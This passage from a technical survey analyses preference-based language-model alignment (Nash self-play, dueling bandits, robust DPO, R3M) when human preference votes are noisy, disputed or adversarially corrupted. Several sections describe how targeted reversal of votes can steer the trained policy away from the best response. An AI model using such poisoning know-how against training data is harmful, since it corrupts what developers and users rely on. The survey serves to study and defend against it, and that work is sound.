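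Both algorithms need an upper limit on the budget in advance, and their guarantees no longer hold if the true budget is larger. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default for ω, since this does not change the order of the regret. For a single source, the corresponding choice is √T. Di and colleagues cite an earlier result that, against an adversary who sees the learner's choices, an algorithm with nearly optimal regret on clean votes can't also keep its regret below order T when the corruption goes well beyond √T.

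The two budgets are on similar scales. An adversary who reverses a fraction δ of all votes in the same direction shifts the preference probability by δ. Random flips shift it less because they partly cancel. If the true probability is 0.6, reversing a random 10% of votes lowers it to 0.58. Over 10,000 votes, this gives C = 1,000 but a total deviation of only 200. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of votes, so neither bound guarantees that the average loss will vanish. However, uniform flips leave the Nash policy of the unregularised game unchanged, so the budgets can greatly overstate the harm when errors are untargeted.

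### Errors that fade, and attention to the worst outcomes

Raters may become more accurate with practice. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this with an error in the perceived difference in utility that shrinks at least as fast as t^(ρ−1), where t is the round and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The total error is then of order T^ρ. They prove that the regret is of order

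d·max(√T, T^ρ),

with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. If the errors shrink like 1/√t, then ρ = 1/2 and they do not change the order of the regret. If ρ = 3/4, the error at round 10,000 is a tenth of its initial size, but the regret is of order 1,000 instead of 100.

The lower bound suggests that steadily improving raters are no easier to learn from than an adversary with the same total budget, because it has the same order as earlier bounds for arbitrary corruption and holds even if the learner knows ρ. Cheng and colleagues say only that the result hints at this, since those earlier bounds concern different kinds of utility and action. For any ρ below 1, the average loss still goes to zero.

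Corruption costs more if the developer cares mainly about bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, replace the average reward with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With at most C reversed votes in K episodes and known transitions, their main bound is of order

(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

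At α = 0.1, the term for ordinary noise grows by a factor of about 3.2 and the term for reversed votes by a factor of 10. The measure can give bad outcomes up to 1/α times their normal weight, so errors concentrated on those outcomes count for much more.

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small synthetic problem with nine possible policies, 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed votes and α = 0.2. Its average regret was 2,603 to 2,700, depending on the type of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but gave all votes equal weight. They acknowledge that a third method, which ignored corruption, can have lower regret over a finite run because it explores less. However, its confidence sets were unreliable. With 80 reversed votes, they excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials.

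### Why most of these bounds do not cover preference games

All four results so far assume a reward or utility, and hence transitive preferences. Shi and colleagues also measure success against a fixed reference policy, which is a different goal from finding the Nash policy even when there is no reward. For example, if the reference policy in Liu and colleagues' three-response game always gives response 1, response 3 does best against it, winning 90% of the time. But response 3 loses to response 2 just as often.

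*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) studies a setting without rewards, in which an adversary chooses a new preference matrix every round, restricted only by antisymmetry. The learner's regret is measured against the item with the highest total Borda score over the run. With a fixed number of items, the best possible regret is of order T^(2/3), which is worse than √T, because an item's Borda score depends on how it does against every other item, including very weak ones. To find out which of two good items has the higher score, the learner may have to keep choosing items it already knows to be poor.

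The Borda winner can be a bad policy in a preference game. In the game by Liu and colleagues, responses 1, 2 and 3 have average win rates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.5 against the other two, so response 2 is the Borda winner. But response 1 beats it 80% of the time, so a policy that always produces response 2 has an exploitability of 0.3. The result by Saha and colleagues also measures regret against the changing preferences, so if an attacker has altered them, low regret means performing well under the altered preferences.

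Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, come closer to preference games. They let two ordinary bandit algorithms play each other, each penalised for losing a comparison. If the true matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, and an adversary changes the outcomes of comparisons with that winner by C in total, the regret bound is 2C plus terms that grow like log T. C includes changes to comparisons that the learner never makes. Because it assumes a Condorcet winner, the bound applies only to games in which one response beats all the others. When they randomly reversed 20% or 40% of the votes in simulations with ten items, every algorithm they tested did worse, but theirs still had the lowest regret.

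| Work | Errors allowed | Order of the regret | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | deviation of ω per source | d√(K/M) + dω | a reward, and a fixed reference policy |
| Di and colleagues | C reversed votes | (d√T + dC)/κ | a linear reward |
| Cheng and colleagues | utility errors that fade like t^(ρ−1) | d·max(√T, T^ρ) | a strongly concave utility with one best action |
| Ni and Lai | C reversed votes | (d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα) | a linear reward |
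| Saha and colleagues | any sequence of matrices | T^(2/3) | comparison with the Borda winner |
| Saha and Gaillard | outcome changes of C in total | log T, plus 2C | a Condorcet winner |

### What carries over to self-play

Another theorem by Saha and Gaillard does not assume a Condorcet winner, so it also holds when preferences are cyclic. For any sequence of preference matrices over N responses, the expected regret against any fixed response is at most 4√(NT) + 1 after T votes. If the matrix does not change, this bound limits each response's expected win rate against the average of all the policies played. With ten responses, about 16,000 votes are enough to ensure that this rate is at most 60%.

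The same reasoning gives a corruption bound for self-play, which we can derive in a few lines. Let πₜ be the policy in round t. The true win rate of response y against it is P(y ≻ πₜ), but the algorithm receives P(y ≻ πₜ) + eₜ(y). Let cₜ be the largest error in round t, ignoring its sign, and let C be the sum of these errors over T rounds. Suppose the algorithm has regret R on the payoffs it receives. For every response y, the received payoffs of y then add up to at most R more than those of the policies played. Each policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so in terms of the true win rates

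sum of P(y ≻ πₜ) ≤ T/2 + R + sum of [average of eₜ under πₜ − eₜ(y)].

Each bracket is at most 2cₜ. Dividing by T turns the left side into the win rate of y against the average policy, and therefore

exploitability of the average policy ≤ (R + 2C)/T.

If the errors are antisymmetric, the altered matrix still gives every policy a win rate of one half against itself. The average of eₜ under πₜ is then zero, so the bound improves to (R + C)/T.

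For mirror descent on ten responses, with received win rates that stay between 0 and 1 and a suitable step size, R is about 107 after 10,000 rounds. An antisymmetric error totalling 50 raises the bound from 0.011 to 0.016. If the error can reach 0.05 in every round, C is 500 and the bound is 0.061, and after a million rounds the bound is still 0.051. However long training lasts, the bound cannot fall below a floor of 0.05, the size of the error per round. A fixed mistaken matrix is one such error, and the earlier game with two nearly tied responses shows that the floor can be real.

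The bracket also shows that antisymmetric errors cancel in the bound if their signed total is zero for each response, even if they are large in individual rounds.

The share of wrong votes is a poor measure of the harm from a targeted attack, as it is with raters who favour assertive answers. Suppose one of ten responses beats each of the others 90% of the time, and every round collects one vote per response. An adversary reverses every vote that this response wins. These reversals make up at most about 9% of all votes once training has moved away from the response. Because the response now appears to lose every comparison, mirror descent drives its probability towards zero, and over a long run the average policy approaches an exploitability of 0.4.

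### Errors early and late in a run

Regret adds up a whole run, so these bounds concern the average policy and say nothing directly about the last one. For Nash-MD, the regularised algorithm by Munos and colleagues, we can extend the recursion that they proved. An error of at most cₜ in the win rates changes one step's effect on the distance from the regularised Nash policy by at most 2ηcₜ, so

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηβ)·Dₜ + 2η² + 2ηcₜ,

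again with received win rates between 0 and 1. Each later round shrinks the effect of an old error by the factor 1 − ηβ. Take β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and a fault that causes errors of 0.5 for 100 rounds. If these are the last 100 rounds, the fault adds up to 0.95 nats to the bound, on top of the 0.2 nats that come from the step size. If the fault ends 5,000 rounds before training does, it adds less than 0.01. For the average policy over 10,000 rounds, the timing makes no difference to the bound, and the same fault adds 0.005 to the exploitability bound if the errors are antisymmetric.

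An error of constant size also persists in the last policy, leaving a floor of 2c/β in this recursion, or 1 nat for c = 0.05 and β = 0.1. When the error is a fixed antisymmetric mistake in the matrix, the ε/β bound on how far the equilibrium moves is tighter.

Early errors may be harder to undo in a neural network. The recursion assumes that every response receives a new win-rate estimate in every round, so a response that lost probability because of false votes can regain it once the votes are correct. A language model receives votes only on responses it samples. If early errors make a good response so unlikely that the model stops producing it, later votes cannot correct the mistake directly.

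## Annotators who disagree and what the game then optimises

A corruption budget counts every departure from an ideal oracle as an error, but two annotators can disagree without either being wrong.

### Disagreement as error and as information

Treating disagreement as error is most justified when the question has a right answer. Suppose one of two solutions to a maths problem is correct and each annotator identifies it 60% of the time. The 60–40 split then reflects only how hard the solutions are to check. If the errors are independent, the majority of 101 votes is right about 98% of the time. People also contradict themselves. Swamy and colleagues cite research on randomness in individual choices, and in one experiment they simulate it by reversing some of the preferences that a true reward implies. If disagreement is error, a cycle in the votes is also an error, and averaging corrects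 it. The unregularised Nash policy already tolerates such errors if most votes in every comparison with the best response are right.

The opposite case is strongest for matters of taste or opinion on which each person would give the same answer tomorrow. No vote is then an error, and a cycle among the majorities reflects the population's actual preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model which gives only one response, even a popular one, can suppress minority preferences, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion. A developer who drops annotators because they often disagree with the majority would remove part of the population from P.

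These two readings require different data. If disagreement is error, any competent annotators will do, and more votes per pair always help. If it is information, the panel needs to be representative, and collecting more votes from the same people won't make it so. A typical dataset mixes maths problems with requests for advice, so neither reading is likely to fit all of it.

### The mix of annotators sets the equilibrium

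Suppose a share w₁ of people rank three responses A-B-C, a share w₂ rank them B-C-A, and a share w₃ rank them C-A-B. Everyone except the B-C-A group prefers A to B, so A beats B by a margin of 1/2 − w₂. Similarly, B beats C by 1/2 − w₃, and C beats A by 1/2 − w₁. If each share is below 1/2, all three margins are positive, and the formula for cycles gives A, B and C the probabilities 1 − 2w₃, 1 − 2w₁ and 1 − 2w₂.

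| Shares of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B | Nash policy for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 49%, 25.5%, 25.5% | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 |
| 51%, 24.5%, 24.5% | 1, 0, 0 |

The convergence theorems apply equally to every row, because each theorem takes P to be the average preference of whichever annotators vote. The choice of annotators therefore determines what the game converges to.

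Hiring more annotators from one group does not necessarily benefit that group. When the A-B-C group grows from a third of the panel to 40%, the probability of C, its last choice, rises as much as the probability of A. If people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, all three groups average 0.5 under the uniform policy. Under the new policy, the A-B-C group still averages 0.5, the B-C-A group falls to 0.4, and the C-A-B group rises to 0.6, although its share of the panel has shrunk. Over-representation clearly helps a group only when the group exceeds half the panel, because the policy then always chooses its favourite.

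Small panels can distort the target even when annotators are recruited fairly. Suppose a population is split equally into three groups, each with a different ranking. If a developer draws three annotators at random, all three groups are represented only 22% of the time. Otherwise at least two annotators share a ranking, and the Nash policy always gives their favourite. With 30 annotators, there is still about a 6% chance that one group has an outright majority.

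The earlier bound for a mistaken matrix limits the damage in win rate. If a share δ of the votes comes from the wrong people, no entry changes by more than δ, and neither does the policy's exploitability among the intended population. Swamy and colleagues point out that combining datasets is safe if the two populations have the same Nash policy, because merging them does not change the outcome.

### What a 60 per cent preference hides

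A 60% preference for response A over response B can arise in at least two ways. Everyone may be undecided and pick A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. The preference matrix contains 0.6 in both cases, so the game is the same, and without regularisation its Nash policy always outputs A.

Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases. In the divided population the two answers always agree, while in the undecided population they agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, provided the person doesn't remember the earlier answer. Comparing different annotators doesn't distinguish the cases, because two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time in both.

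Real populations may lie between these extremes. If person i picks A with probability pᵢ, and pᵢ has mean 0.6 and variance v across people, a person asked twice gives the same answer with probability 0.52 + 2v. A self-agreement rate of 80% would give v = 0.14, compared with a maximum of 0.24 when one group always picks A and the other always picks B. The preference matrix records only the mean, so v cannot be estimated from a dataset of any size with one vote per person.

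A developer's next step should depend on which population they have. People in the undecided population probably care little which response they get. In the divided population, 40% of users always get the response they reject, and a model that could distinguish the factions could satisfy everyone.

### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues used simulation to estimate how common cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the share of people who hold each ranking describes a population. About 6% of all possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. This estimate treats every mix as equally likely, which may not be true of real populations, but it shows that cycles do not require a finely balanced example.

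They also prove results for many responses under the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the next response with probability proportional to the weights of those left. If at least three people rank n responses this way, and the weights stay within fixed limits, their majorities contain a cycle with probability at least 1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of people and the limits. With three annotators, the probability that some response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner) falls roughly like 1/√n. With larger odd panels it falls faster, and the rate approaches 1/n as the panel grows.

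These theorems are good evidence that small panels produce cyclic data, but weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers a response of weight λ to one of weight λ′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. An unlimited population of such people therefore has no cycles, apart from exact ties. The cycles appear because only m people vote while the number of responses grows, so they are the accidental kind that larger panels remove. The 6% estimate is more relevant to whether the underlying preferences are cyclic, since it concerns the population itself.

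### Which responses the Nash policy can contain

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the unregularised Nash policy always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it randomises among responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, but it may exclude some members. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the only Nash policy gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero, even though the fourth wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others.

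The Condorcet winner can be a response that a minority ranks last. Liu, Long and colleagues describe five annotators, of whom three rank the responses 3-1-2 and two rank them 1-2-3. Response 3 wins every comparison by three votes to two, so the Nash policy always chooses it, although two annotators rank it last. A fully optimised reward model would select response 1, which is everyone's first or second choice and has the best average rank. They consider this a flaw in reward models, because a majority prefers response 3 to response 1. Someone who wants a response that nobody strongly dislikes could consider it an advantage.

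How accurate does the oracle have to be for these properties to survive? Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games in which the payoff is some function Ψ of the true preference probability instead of the probability itself. Such a function can also describe an imperfect preference model. They prove that the game always selects the Condorcet winner, whenever one exists, if and only if

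Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The oracle can thus misestimate every margin as long as it identifies each majority correctly. To keep the solution inside the Smith set when Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the payoffs must also be antisymmetric, meaning Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Shi, Liu and colleagues note that several preference models in practical use do not guarantee antisymmetry.

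In a numerical example based on their proof, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and all three beat a fourth 55% of the time. Suppose the oracle understates large wins, returning 0.6 for a true 0.9, but returns 0.1, 0.45 and 0.5 correctly. Under this oracle, a uniform mixture of the three good responses scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4 against itself, while the fourth response scores 0.45 against each of them. The policy with the best worst-case payoff therefore always gives the fourth response, even though it loses to all the others. Averaging over both presentation orders, as for position bias, restores antisymmetry and prevents this.

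Some developers might prefer a model that gives each response in proportion to its popularity, so that a 60–40 split in opinion becomes a 60–40 split in answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable choice of Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target exactly, even under Bradley-Terry. KL regularisation can come close in simple cases. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised game at β = 0.25 gives a response preferred 60% of the time a probability of 60%, and one preferred 80% of the time a probability of 77%. At β = 0.01, a response preferred 60% of the time gets a probability of more than 99.99%.

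### How much average welfare the game can lose

A vote records which response a person prefers but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost as a result. It gives each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response, and assumes that a person picks A over B with probability σ(s·(u(A) − u(B))). The number s, the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the population where this ratio is largest.

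For the Nash policy the proof is short. Whatever a person's utilities u and v for two responses,

σ(s·(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s·(u/4 − ℓ·v), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

Let u belong to a response from the Nash policy and v to one from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Its average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the best possible, and its distortion is at most

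1/(4ℓ) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

The bound is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. Under a KL constraint, it holds relative to the best policy that satisfies the same constraint. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and can grow exponentially in s under a KL constraint.

The guarantee on average welfare gets worse as annotators become more reliable. An annotator who wavers between two responses reveals that they value them about equally, whereas a perfectly consistent annotator votes the same way whether the difference is slight or large. Some randomness in individual votes therefore helps if the aim is average welfare, although it slows convergence.

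If each person gives only one comparison, no method can improve on this distortion in the worst case. The proof uses an example with one valuable response among many ordinary ones. At s = 5, suppose about 20% of people give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the other 80% give A a utility of 0 and everything else 0.1. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. Response A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but the votes don't reveal which response is A. With several votes per person, a method could in principle find A from the correlations between each person's votes. Gölz and colleagues show that even then, the same limit holds for any method that gives a response beaten by all the others a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. This includes the Nash policy,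 which gives such a response zero probability.

The same inequality bounds the welfare lost to oracle error. If a policy has exploitability g, the guarantee on its average utility falls by at most 4g/s. At s = 5, a preference matrix that is wrong by up to 0.05 in every entry lowers the guarantee by at most 0.04. This is small compared with the loss from not knowing how strongly people feel, which can reach 60% of the best achievable utility at the same s. These figures assume that utilities can be added across people and that everyone has the same s, and both assumptions are debatable.

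### Objectives that take groups into account

If disagreement comes from identifiable groups, a training method can take those groups into account instead of averaging over them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Shi, Liu and colleagues cite as an attempt to protect minority opinions, models the annotators as a mixture of groups and trains the policy for the worst-off group. In the three-group cycle, with first, second and third choices again worth 1, 0.5 and 0, this produces the uniform policy whether the groups' shares are equal or 40, 30 and 30 per cent, so hiring more annotators from one group no longer shifts the target.

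In exchange, a group of 1% has as much influence as one of 99%. The guarantee also depends on identifying the groups correctly. If the mixture model classifies careless votes as a minority opinion, the policy may be trained to satisfy preferences that nobody holds. Gölz and colleagues point out that unlabelled users who each supply one comparison cannot be clustered, so finding the groups takes several comparisons per person.

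A multiplayer game can make each group of annotators a player with its own utility. An equilibrium then guarantees less than in the two-player preference game, because there can be several equilibria with different payoffs, and some may be bad for everyone. The developer also has to know each group's utility, and Cai and colleagues warn that groups may misreport their preferences to influence the model. If the additional players are instead policies, each scored by its average win rate over the others under one pooled preference matrix, the ordinary Nash policy is still an equilibrium, and adding players does not by itself identify who disagrees.

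*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the most explicit guarantee for groups. Its algorithm, GLHF, keeps one policy per group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups, which may overlap. Each vote updates all the groups that contain the voter. With enough votes, no fixed policy within the KL constraint can beat GLHF by much, on average, in any group. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds for every group separately, and it approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the constraint allows.

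The number of votes required grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. For one prompt with ten responses and ten groups, the theorem requires about 760,000 votes from a group's members to bring the exploitability within that group down to 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the group makes up 5% of users, that means collecting about 15 million votes across all users. The guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, which raises the usual problem of storing those policies when the networks are large.

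Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Across six overlapping groups, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a single Nash policy for everyone. Giving all four coffees with equal probability scored 1.12. The single Nash policy raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. On synthetic ratings from a language model given sixteen personas, GLHF scored 1.07 and the single policy 1.36. Both studies are exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

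GLHF requires each user's group memberships in both training and deployment, so it can't help a model that must give everyone the same answer. The groups must also be informative, because Brodkey and colleagues prove that if membership is unrelated to preferences, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case welfare guarantee of a single policy.

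## Algorithms that model the oracle's errors

Training for each group separately makes sense when disagreement between annotators is real. A developer who believes that some votes are mistakes can instead model those mistakes during training. The model may assume a single flip rate, a few bad labels among many good ones, a fraction of the data under an attacker's control, or a set of matrices, any of which could be the true one. These models lead to different guarantees, and each guarantee depends on a number that somebody has to supply.

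### Correcting votes at a known flip rate

Suppose the oracle reverses every answer with the same known probability q, below 1/2. A vote z for response y over y′, recorded as 1 or 0, then has mean q + (1 − 2q)·P(y ≻ y′). Solving for P gives the corrected vote

(z − q)/(1 − 2q),

which equals the true preference probability on average. At q = 0.3, a win counts as 1.75 and a loss as −0.75. The division multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 6.25 at q = 0.3 and 25 at q = 0.4. On close pairs, a developer therefore needs 6.25 times as many votes at q = 0.3 as with an honest oracle. One-sided pairs cost more. If P = 0.9, an honest vote has a variance of 0.09 and a corrected one 1.40, about 16 times as much.

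Corrected votes can replace raw ones in mirror-descent self-play, and a short calculation shows what they do there. Subtracting q lowers every response's exponent by the same amount, so rescaling the probabilities removes it. The division acts like a larger step size. With η′ = η/(1 − 2q) and β′ = (1 − 2q)·β, the corrected update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−η′β′) · μ(y)^(η′β′) · exp(η′·z(y)).

Correcting the votes is equivalent to running the ordinary update on raw votes with a weaker KL penalty. It therefore has the same effect as the earlier remedy of multiplying β by 1 − 2q. Without a KL penalty, the correction changes only the step size.

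The convergence proofs also carry over. For Nash-MD with one vote per response, the bound on the distance from the regularised Nash policy becomes 8/(β²(1 − 2q)²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the bound reaches 0.01 nats after 500,000 rounds, compared with 80,000 without noise (q = 0).

### Robust DPO

The idea entered preference training through fixed datasets. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead of the vote. Let L(y ≻ y′) be the DPO loss when the dataset records y as the winner. Robust DPO replaces it with

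[(1 − q)·L(y ≻ y′) − q·L(y′ ≻ y)]/(1 − 2q).

Averaged over the random flip, this loss equals the loss on the true label. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a known, uniform flip rate q. If the policies are built on d fixed features and the data cover those features well, the trained policy's reward falls short of the best by order √(d/n)/(1 − 2q), where n is the number of comparisons. The required dataset therefore grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2q)².

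Conservative DPO, a common heuristic, adds the loss for the swapped pair, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. Adding it is a form of label smoothing, which further shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and votes are flipped with probability q = 0.3, so the recorded votes average 0.66. With unlimited data and a flexible model, ordinary DPO learns 0.66, conservative DPO learns 0.564 and robust DPO learns 0.9.

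Robust DPO's gradient on a recorded pair is the ordinary DPO gradient with q/(1 − 2q) added to the weight, so it keeps favouring the recorded winner however large the log-ratio becomes. If each pair appears only once in the data, a network could lower the loss without limit by making the log-ratio ever larger. The theorem avoids this by bounding the parameters. An alternative is to keep the usual likelihood but apply it to the noisy votes, giving the recorded winner probability q + (1 − 2q)·σ(·). Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. With enough data, however, its minimum is still at the true preferences, and the loss on any single label cannot fall below a fixed level.

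Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction extends to IPO. This version is more useful for preference games, because IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry and its online form is a self-play method. IPO normally moves β times the difference in log-ratios towards 1/2 in favour of the recorded winner. The corrected loss raises this target to 1/(2(1 − 2q)), or 1.25 at q = 0.3. The target is finite, and the change again amounts to lowering β.

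These results describe the minimum of a loss, but developers usually stop training before reaching it. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) analyse training for a finite number of steps. They cover mislabelled and uncertain votes, and a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Their guarantees describe how generalisation decays as the noise rate rises.

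### When the flip rate is wrong, or not uniform

If the developer assumes a rate q̂ and the true rate is q, the corrected margins are off by a factor of (1 − 2q)/(1 − 2q̂). Assuming 0.3 when the true rate is 0.1 doubles every margin, so a true probability of 0.9 comes out as 1.3, and a penalty of β = 0.1 acts like 0.05. The reverse mistake makes the same penalty act like 0.2. As long as both rates are below 1/2, a wrong q̂ is a fairly mild error, since it changes only how closely the policy follows the reference model.

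Flip rates that vary between pairs are a bigger problem. In the three-response game, flipping 30% of the answers for responses 2 and 3, and none for the other pairs, moved the Nash policy to (0.19, 0.47, 0.35). If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the overall flip rate is 10%. Correcting every vote for a 10% flip rate enlarges all three margins by the same factor, so the Nash policy stays wrong.

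*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses two error rates. The oracle reverses a share ε₀ of the votes for y and a share ε₁ of the votes against it. The corrected vote is then (z − ε₁)/(1 − ε₀ − ε₁). In the earlier example, the assertive response truly wins 40% of comparisons but receives 58% of the votes. The errors all favour it, so setting ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 0.3 recovers the true 40%. A single rate of 0.18, the overall share of wrong labels, gives 62.5%, which is less accurate than the raw votes. To use two rates, the developer has to know which response in each pair is the assertive one.

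### A few bad labels among many good ones

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do not need a flip rate. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels follow Bradley-Terry and that a few do not. It gives every recorded label i its own allowance δᵢ, so that the model predicts the label with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′) + δᵢ), where y is the recorded winner. Training minimises the average of

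−log σ(r(y) − r(y′) + δᵢ) + λ·|δᵢ|.

The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to set most allowances to exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best allowance has a simple formula:

δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − [r(y) − r(y′)], 0}.

At λ = 0.4, a label that the reward model considers at least 60% likely gets no allowance, and a less likely label gets just enough to bring it up to 60%. A label's influence on the reward model equals one minus its predicted probability after any allowance, so it cannot exceed 0.4, whereas in ordinary training it can approach 1. R3M therefore limits the influence of a bad label without removing it. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a loss under which a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model's score for the wrongly rejected response rises.

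Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a finite table of N prompt-response combinations. If k of the n labels are corrupted, each by a bounded amount, the mean squared error of the fitted reward differences on the training pairs is at most of order (k + N)/n. This bound goes to zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If labels are flipped at random at a constant rate of 5%, k/n stays at about 0.05, so the bound does not guarantee convergence.

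The theorem also covers only a case in which R3M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. It sets the penalty weight to 1/n on the averaged loss, which is λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value, raising an allowance always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so every δᵢ is zero. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary fitting tolerates rare bad labels. The evidence for the allowances comes from experiments in robotics and text generation, in which R3M did better than standard training.

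In preference games, outlier methods risk treating honest votes against the majority as mistakes, because the two look the same. If 70% of people prefer y and a method discards half of the dissenting votes, the estimate rises to 82%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often this happens in simulations with clear-cut flips. A mean-shift estimator, which like R3M adjusts each comparison separately, found nearly every flipped label but also flagged 28–37% of the clean ones. The paper's own method found 70–98% of the flips and flagged about 1% of clean comparisons or fewer, but it was tuned on clean validation data, which a developer may not have.

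R3M can distinguish outliers from preferences only because Bradley-Terry links the pairs through shared scores. In a general preference model with a free parameter for each pair, a 30% dissenting vote could be either error or opinion, and the data can't show which.

### A fixed fraction of corrupted data

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the number of bad comparisons to grow with the dataset. An attacker inspects all the data and may change a fraction f of the comparisons in any way, including the recorded features of the responses. The algorithm has to know f. It fits a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, alternating between two steps:

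1. keep the fraction 1 − f of comparisons that the current reward model finds most likely;
2. refit the reward model to those comparisons.

If the data cover every direction in the space of features, the fitted reward is good enough to use directly, and the policy's shortfall is nearly proportional to f. With weaker coverage, the algorithm keeps a set of plausible reward models and chooses a policy pessimistically. The shortfall is then of order f^(1/4), or √f under a different coverage condition. For f = 0.01, these powers are 0.32 and 0.1, which the bound multiplies by constants that grow with the number of features. More data do not reduce this part of the bound.

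Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate corrupted votes on one pair of responses. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so if annotators compare each pair equally often, an attacker who corrupts 1% of all votes can change 45% of the votes on one pair.

The analysis assumes a linear reward, which excludes cyclic preferences. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to games between several agents and computes an approximate Nash equilibrium from corrupted comparisons when the data has uniform coverage. Its algorithm still learns reward models from the comparisons, whereas the payoff in a preference game is the win probability itself.

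### Optimising against the worst plausible matrix

Ahmed and colleagues work with preference matrices directly and make no assumption about where the errors come from. Their method, Robust Nash Alignment, starts from an estimated matrix P-hat and considers every antisymmetric matrix P that satisfies

sum over all pairs of KL(P(y ≻ y′), P-hat(y ≻ y′)) ≤ ρ.

Each term compares two biased coins and is at least twice the squared difference between their probabilities. No entry can therefore be wrong by more than √(ρ/2), which is about 0.16 at ρ = 0.05. The errors in all pairs share the budget ρ. The goal is the policy π that maximises

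min over π′ and P of [P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π, μ) + β·KL(π′, μ)].

If this ambiguity set contains the true matrix, the policy's payoff in the true regularised game is at least the worst-case value.

The robust objective can also choose between policies when the ordinary game has more than one Nash policy. Suppose the estimate P-hat shows three responses exactly tied, and there is no KL penalty. Every policy is then a Nash policy of P-hat. With ρ = 0.05, a policy that always gives the same response has a win rate of 34% against the worst-case matrix and opponent. The uniform mixture has a worst-case win rate of 43%, because the budget has to be divided between two pairs of responses, so the robust objective selects the mixture.

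Finding the worst case is difficult even for a fixed policy π. It requires minimising the payoff over both the opponent and the matrix P, and the payoff contains their product. Substituting the opponent's best reply leaves a concave function of P to minimise over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from the opponent's KL penalty. At β = 0, some single response is always a best opponent, so solving one convex problem per response and taking the lowest result would be enough.

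### The four-player game

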